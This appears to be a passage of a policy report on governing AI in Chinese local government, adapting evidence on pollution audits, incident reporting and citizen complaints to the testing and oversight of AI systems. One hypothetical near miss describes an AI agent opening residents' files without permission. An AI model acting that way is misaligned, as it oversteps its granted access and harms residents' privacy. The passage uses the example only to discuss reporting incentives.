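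If China required an outside body to test high-risk AI systems, cities and companies would need assessors, and someone would have to choose and pay them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who does this. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had needed a yearly audit by a certified firm, which the factory chose and paid. A firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when taking all the measurements at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, and some auditors evidently took no measurements at all.

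In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator on 473 factories in the state's two largest cities. They left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest.

| Change | In Gujarat | For AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | a lottery assigned an auditor to each factory | a national body draws the assessor by lot |
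| Who pays | a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work | every operator pays into a fund that pays a fixed fee |
| Who checks the checker | engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of readings, usually within weeks | a second team repeats a fifth of the tests on the same version |
| What accuracy earns | in the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy | higher fees for assessors whose results match the repeat tests |

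Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below it, as readings for blue-sky days had been in Chinese cities. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on the factories where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the system, more than the auditors' character, caused the false reports.

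Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the factories with the new audits. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. An honest report on an AI system would therefore do less good if no regulator was ready to suspend a system that failed badly.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed. But they argue that the changes depend on one another, and that side payments could easily undermine a higher fee if nobody repeated the readings. China's air monitoring reform illustrates this. The ministry chose and paid the companies, as in Gujarat, but left the cities free to offer them other business. AI assessors would need to be banned from selling anything else to the places they assess. Fisman and colleagues suggest that such a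 ban might have put companies off bidding for the monitoring work, so the assessors' fee would have to make up for the lost business.

Repeat tests would catch an assessor who cheats regularly. If a second team repeats a fifth of the assessments, an assessor who invents the results of 15 has about a 96 per cent chance that the team will repeat at least one of them. The comparison has to allow for chance, because two honest teams will not get identical results. If a chatbot gives bad answers 10 per cent of the time and each team asks 500 different questions, their results will differ by more than about four percentage points only one time in twenty. A larger gap would deserve an explanation. The company would have to keep the tested version unchanged until the second team has finished.

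China's present system for public chatbots is weaker than Gujarat's old system in one respect, because the company tests its own model instead of hiring an auditor, but stronger in another, because provincial and central regulators then test the model as well. The lottery would add most by checking things that the filing test does not cover, such as whether a hospital's model misses tumours or whether a welfare office's model applies the right income limit. Medical models would be the hardest to check, because judging their answers takes specialists, and there may be few who do not work with the hospitals in question.

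### Making it safer to report

The people who run a system usually know about its faults before outside monitors and assessors do. A lighter penalty for accidents that are reported promptly could persuade them to report. In the earlier calculation, a county head gained by hiding an accident if the chance of discovery was below 40 per cent. If a prompt report halves the penalty for the accident, the county head gains by hiding it only if that chance is below 20 per cent. China's cybersecurity rules already allow reductions of this kind.

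The discount would make the official figures look worse. In the earlier example of 100 accidents with evenly spread chances of discovery, the official count was 68. With the discount, officials would hide only 20 accidents, superiors would discover two of them, and the count would rise to 82, although nothing had become more dangerous. A province that ranked its cities by reported accidents would punish the cities that reported honestly. The discount might also make officials less careful. If accidents rose to 110, the official count would reach 90, and no one could tell from the figures alone how much of the rise was real. A discount that applied only to officials who had tested the system beforehand would lessen this problem.

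Near misses are faults that could have caused harm but did not, such as an AI agent that opens residents' files without permission and sends them nowhere. Waiving the penalty for a near miss is not enough to get officials to report it. Suppose an official would give up one point to avoid the effort of writing a report, and would lose ten if caught without one. If the chance of being caught is 2 per cent, an official who stays silent loses only a fifth of a point on average. Superiors would have to make reporting almost effortless or give a little credit for it, and accept that some offices will report trivial faults to raise their totals.

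Some Chinese evidence on reporting comes from workplace accidents, but only from individual cases. Outsiders revealed the hidden deaths at the Babao and Lijiawa mines, so tip-offs can expose a cover-up. The two cases do not show whether lighter penalties would have led the companies or officials to admit the deaths.

Staff will be the main source of tip-offs about AI, because a data leak leaves no bereaved families to report it. Suppose five people in a county office know about a leak, and each has a 5 per cent chance of telling a national regulator. The chance that at least one of them does so is 23 per cent, which is low enough that the county head in the example would hide the leak. If protection from dismissal raised each person's chance to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one report would rise to 67 per cent, and the county head would no longer gain by hiding the leak. But staff would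 have to trust that protection, which is difficult when the county head may be one of their superiors.

The route a tip-off takes therefore matters. The central environmental teams had the city's own environmental bureau verify residents' complaints under their supervision. This is efficient for a smoky chimney, but a complaint about a leak could go to the office that is hiding the leak. Leaked emails studied by Pan and Chen also showed that a prefecture held back complaints about its own government's wrongdoing. A hotline for staff would be safer if the national body investigated without naming the county's informant, or tested several offices at once so that nobody could tell which one had prompted the visit.

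Tip-offs from the public have worked in pollution control. Dialogue Earth describes an experiment in which University of Chicago researchers used open data to spot companies breaking emissions rules and recruited volunteers to file nearly 3,000 appeals. Some volunteers appealed publicly to local regulators on the social network Weibo, while others privately contacted a government hotline, officials or the companies themselves. The appeals brought 1,161 official replies. Both kinds improved the companies' environmental performance, but public appeals improved it more. Residents have no similar open data for spotting violations involving AI.

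Without such data, people report what they notice. Wu found that complaints to the central teams ranged from barbecue stalls to aluminium smelters, but that residents could not pick out the worst power plants. In a research brief, Karplus and Wu conclude that the complaint channel did not make the inspections more effective in the long run. Residents also filed fewer complaints in the second round where air pollution had returned to its old level after the first, presumably because they had stopped expecting results. Some complaints are also false alarms. *Spatial Analysis of Citizens’ Environmental Complaints in China* examined 5,796 complaints made to the environment ministry between 2013 and 2017, of which officials had verified about 76 per cent. The verified share would probably be lower for complaints about AI, because a resident who suspects an unfair decision cannot see how the office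 reached it.

### Moving the decision upwards

Beijing has also asked many local governments to stop running their own AI systems, while all these remedies assume that thousands of them will continue. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which it issued in October 2025 with the National Development and Reform Commission, apply to government offices. Counties and lower levels should "in principle" use the models and computing power of the government above them and not build their own. Prefectures should follow their province's requirements, and provinces should keep a single register of government models, data and computing power. Any AI safety score would also need a reliable register.

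The guidelines contain more safety duties than the local AI plans. Departments should test a model before launch, including its answers and the data connected to it, keep and audit logs, and report safety incidents. For common uses, such as answering residents' questions, they should adopt only models that a company has filed. AI should play a supporting role, with labels on what it produces and visible warnings about its limits. The labels would give residents a reason to check answers written by a machine. The guidelines also criticise "digital formalism", which includes chasing new concepts for their own sake and forcing staff to use systems that do not work.

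The document's weakness is enforcement. It describes itself as a basic reference, sets no deadlines and no penalties for officials who ignore it, and would have departments audit their own logs. It also appeared seven months after 72 provincial and city governments had installed DeepSeek. Because it encourages offices to explore AI agents, an official in Longgang could have cited it five months after it appeared to support OpenClaw projects in government services.

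Sharing a model changes the risk as well as the cost. Suppose 100 counties each build a chatbot, and each chatbot has a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault. On average, five counties will have one. If all 100 use the province's model and it also has a 5 per cent chance of a fault, the average is still five, but usually no county is affected and occasionally all of them are. The advantage of sharing is that a province can test one model far more thoroughly than a county could. If this cuts the chance of a fault to 1 per cent, the average falls to one county. The disadvantage is that no neighbouring county has a different system that could fill in during a failure or reveal an error by giving different answers. Counties would still connect the shared model to their own documents, so an outdated list of benefit rules could mislead residents however good the model was.

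In October 2026 the Party and the State Council issued guidelines on high-tech development that tell officials to avoid blind investment and "swarm-like" rushes into new sectors, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). Under the guidelines, officials responsible for major losses from blind investment will be held accountable. This is the most direct central response so far to the kind of race that produced idle computing centres.

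The penalty is for losing money, however, and an AI system can harm people without losing any. The penalty could even encourage careless use, because a leader who has built an unneeded computing centre can avoid a recorded loss by finding uses for it, and the quickest customers to find may be the city's own hospitals and offices. The same guidelines call for full implementation of AI Plus and a faster rollout of smart products, so officials have to judge for themselves when enthusiasm becomes a swarm. The guidelines also call for risk-warning and emergency-response systems for AI, but without the personal accountability that applies to bad investments.

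Centralisation also has drawbacks. Luo and colleagues found that industries promoted by the central government suit local conditions less well than locally chosen ones. Kostka and Nahm's *Central–Local Relations* (2017) questions the common assumption that more central control would improve China's environment. The power plants that returned to polluting soonest were the ones that answered to Beijing.

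These drawbacks mostly concern what a place should build or buy, which depends on local conditions. Safety checks depend much less on local conditions, since a leaked welfare record does the same harm in a poor county as in Shenzhen. This is a reason to centralise the testing, the logs and the hotline while letting counties decide whether a chatbot is worth having. The October 2025 guidelines come close to this division, but they let a province provide the shared model and leave its own departments to test it and audit the logs. A fault would then embarrass the office responsible for finding it, as bad air once embarrassed the cities that ran the air-quality monitors.
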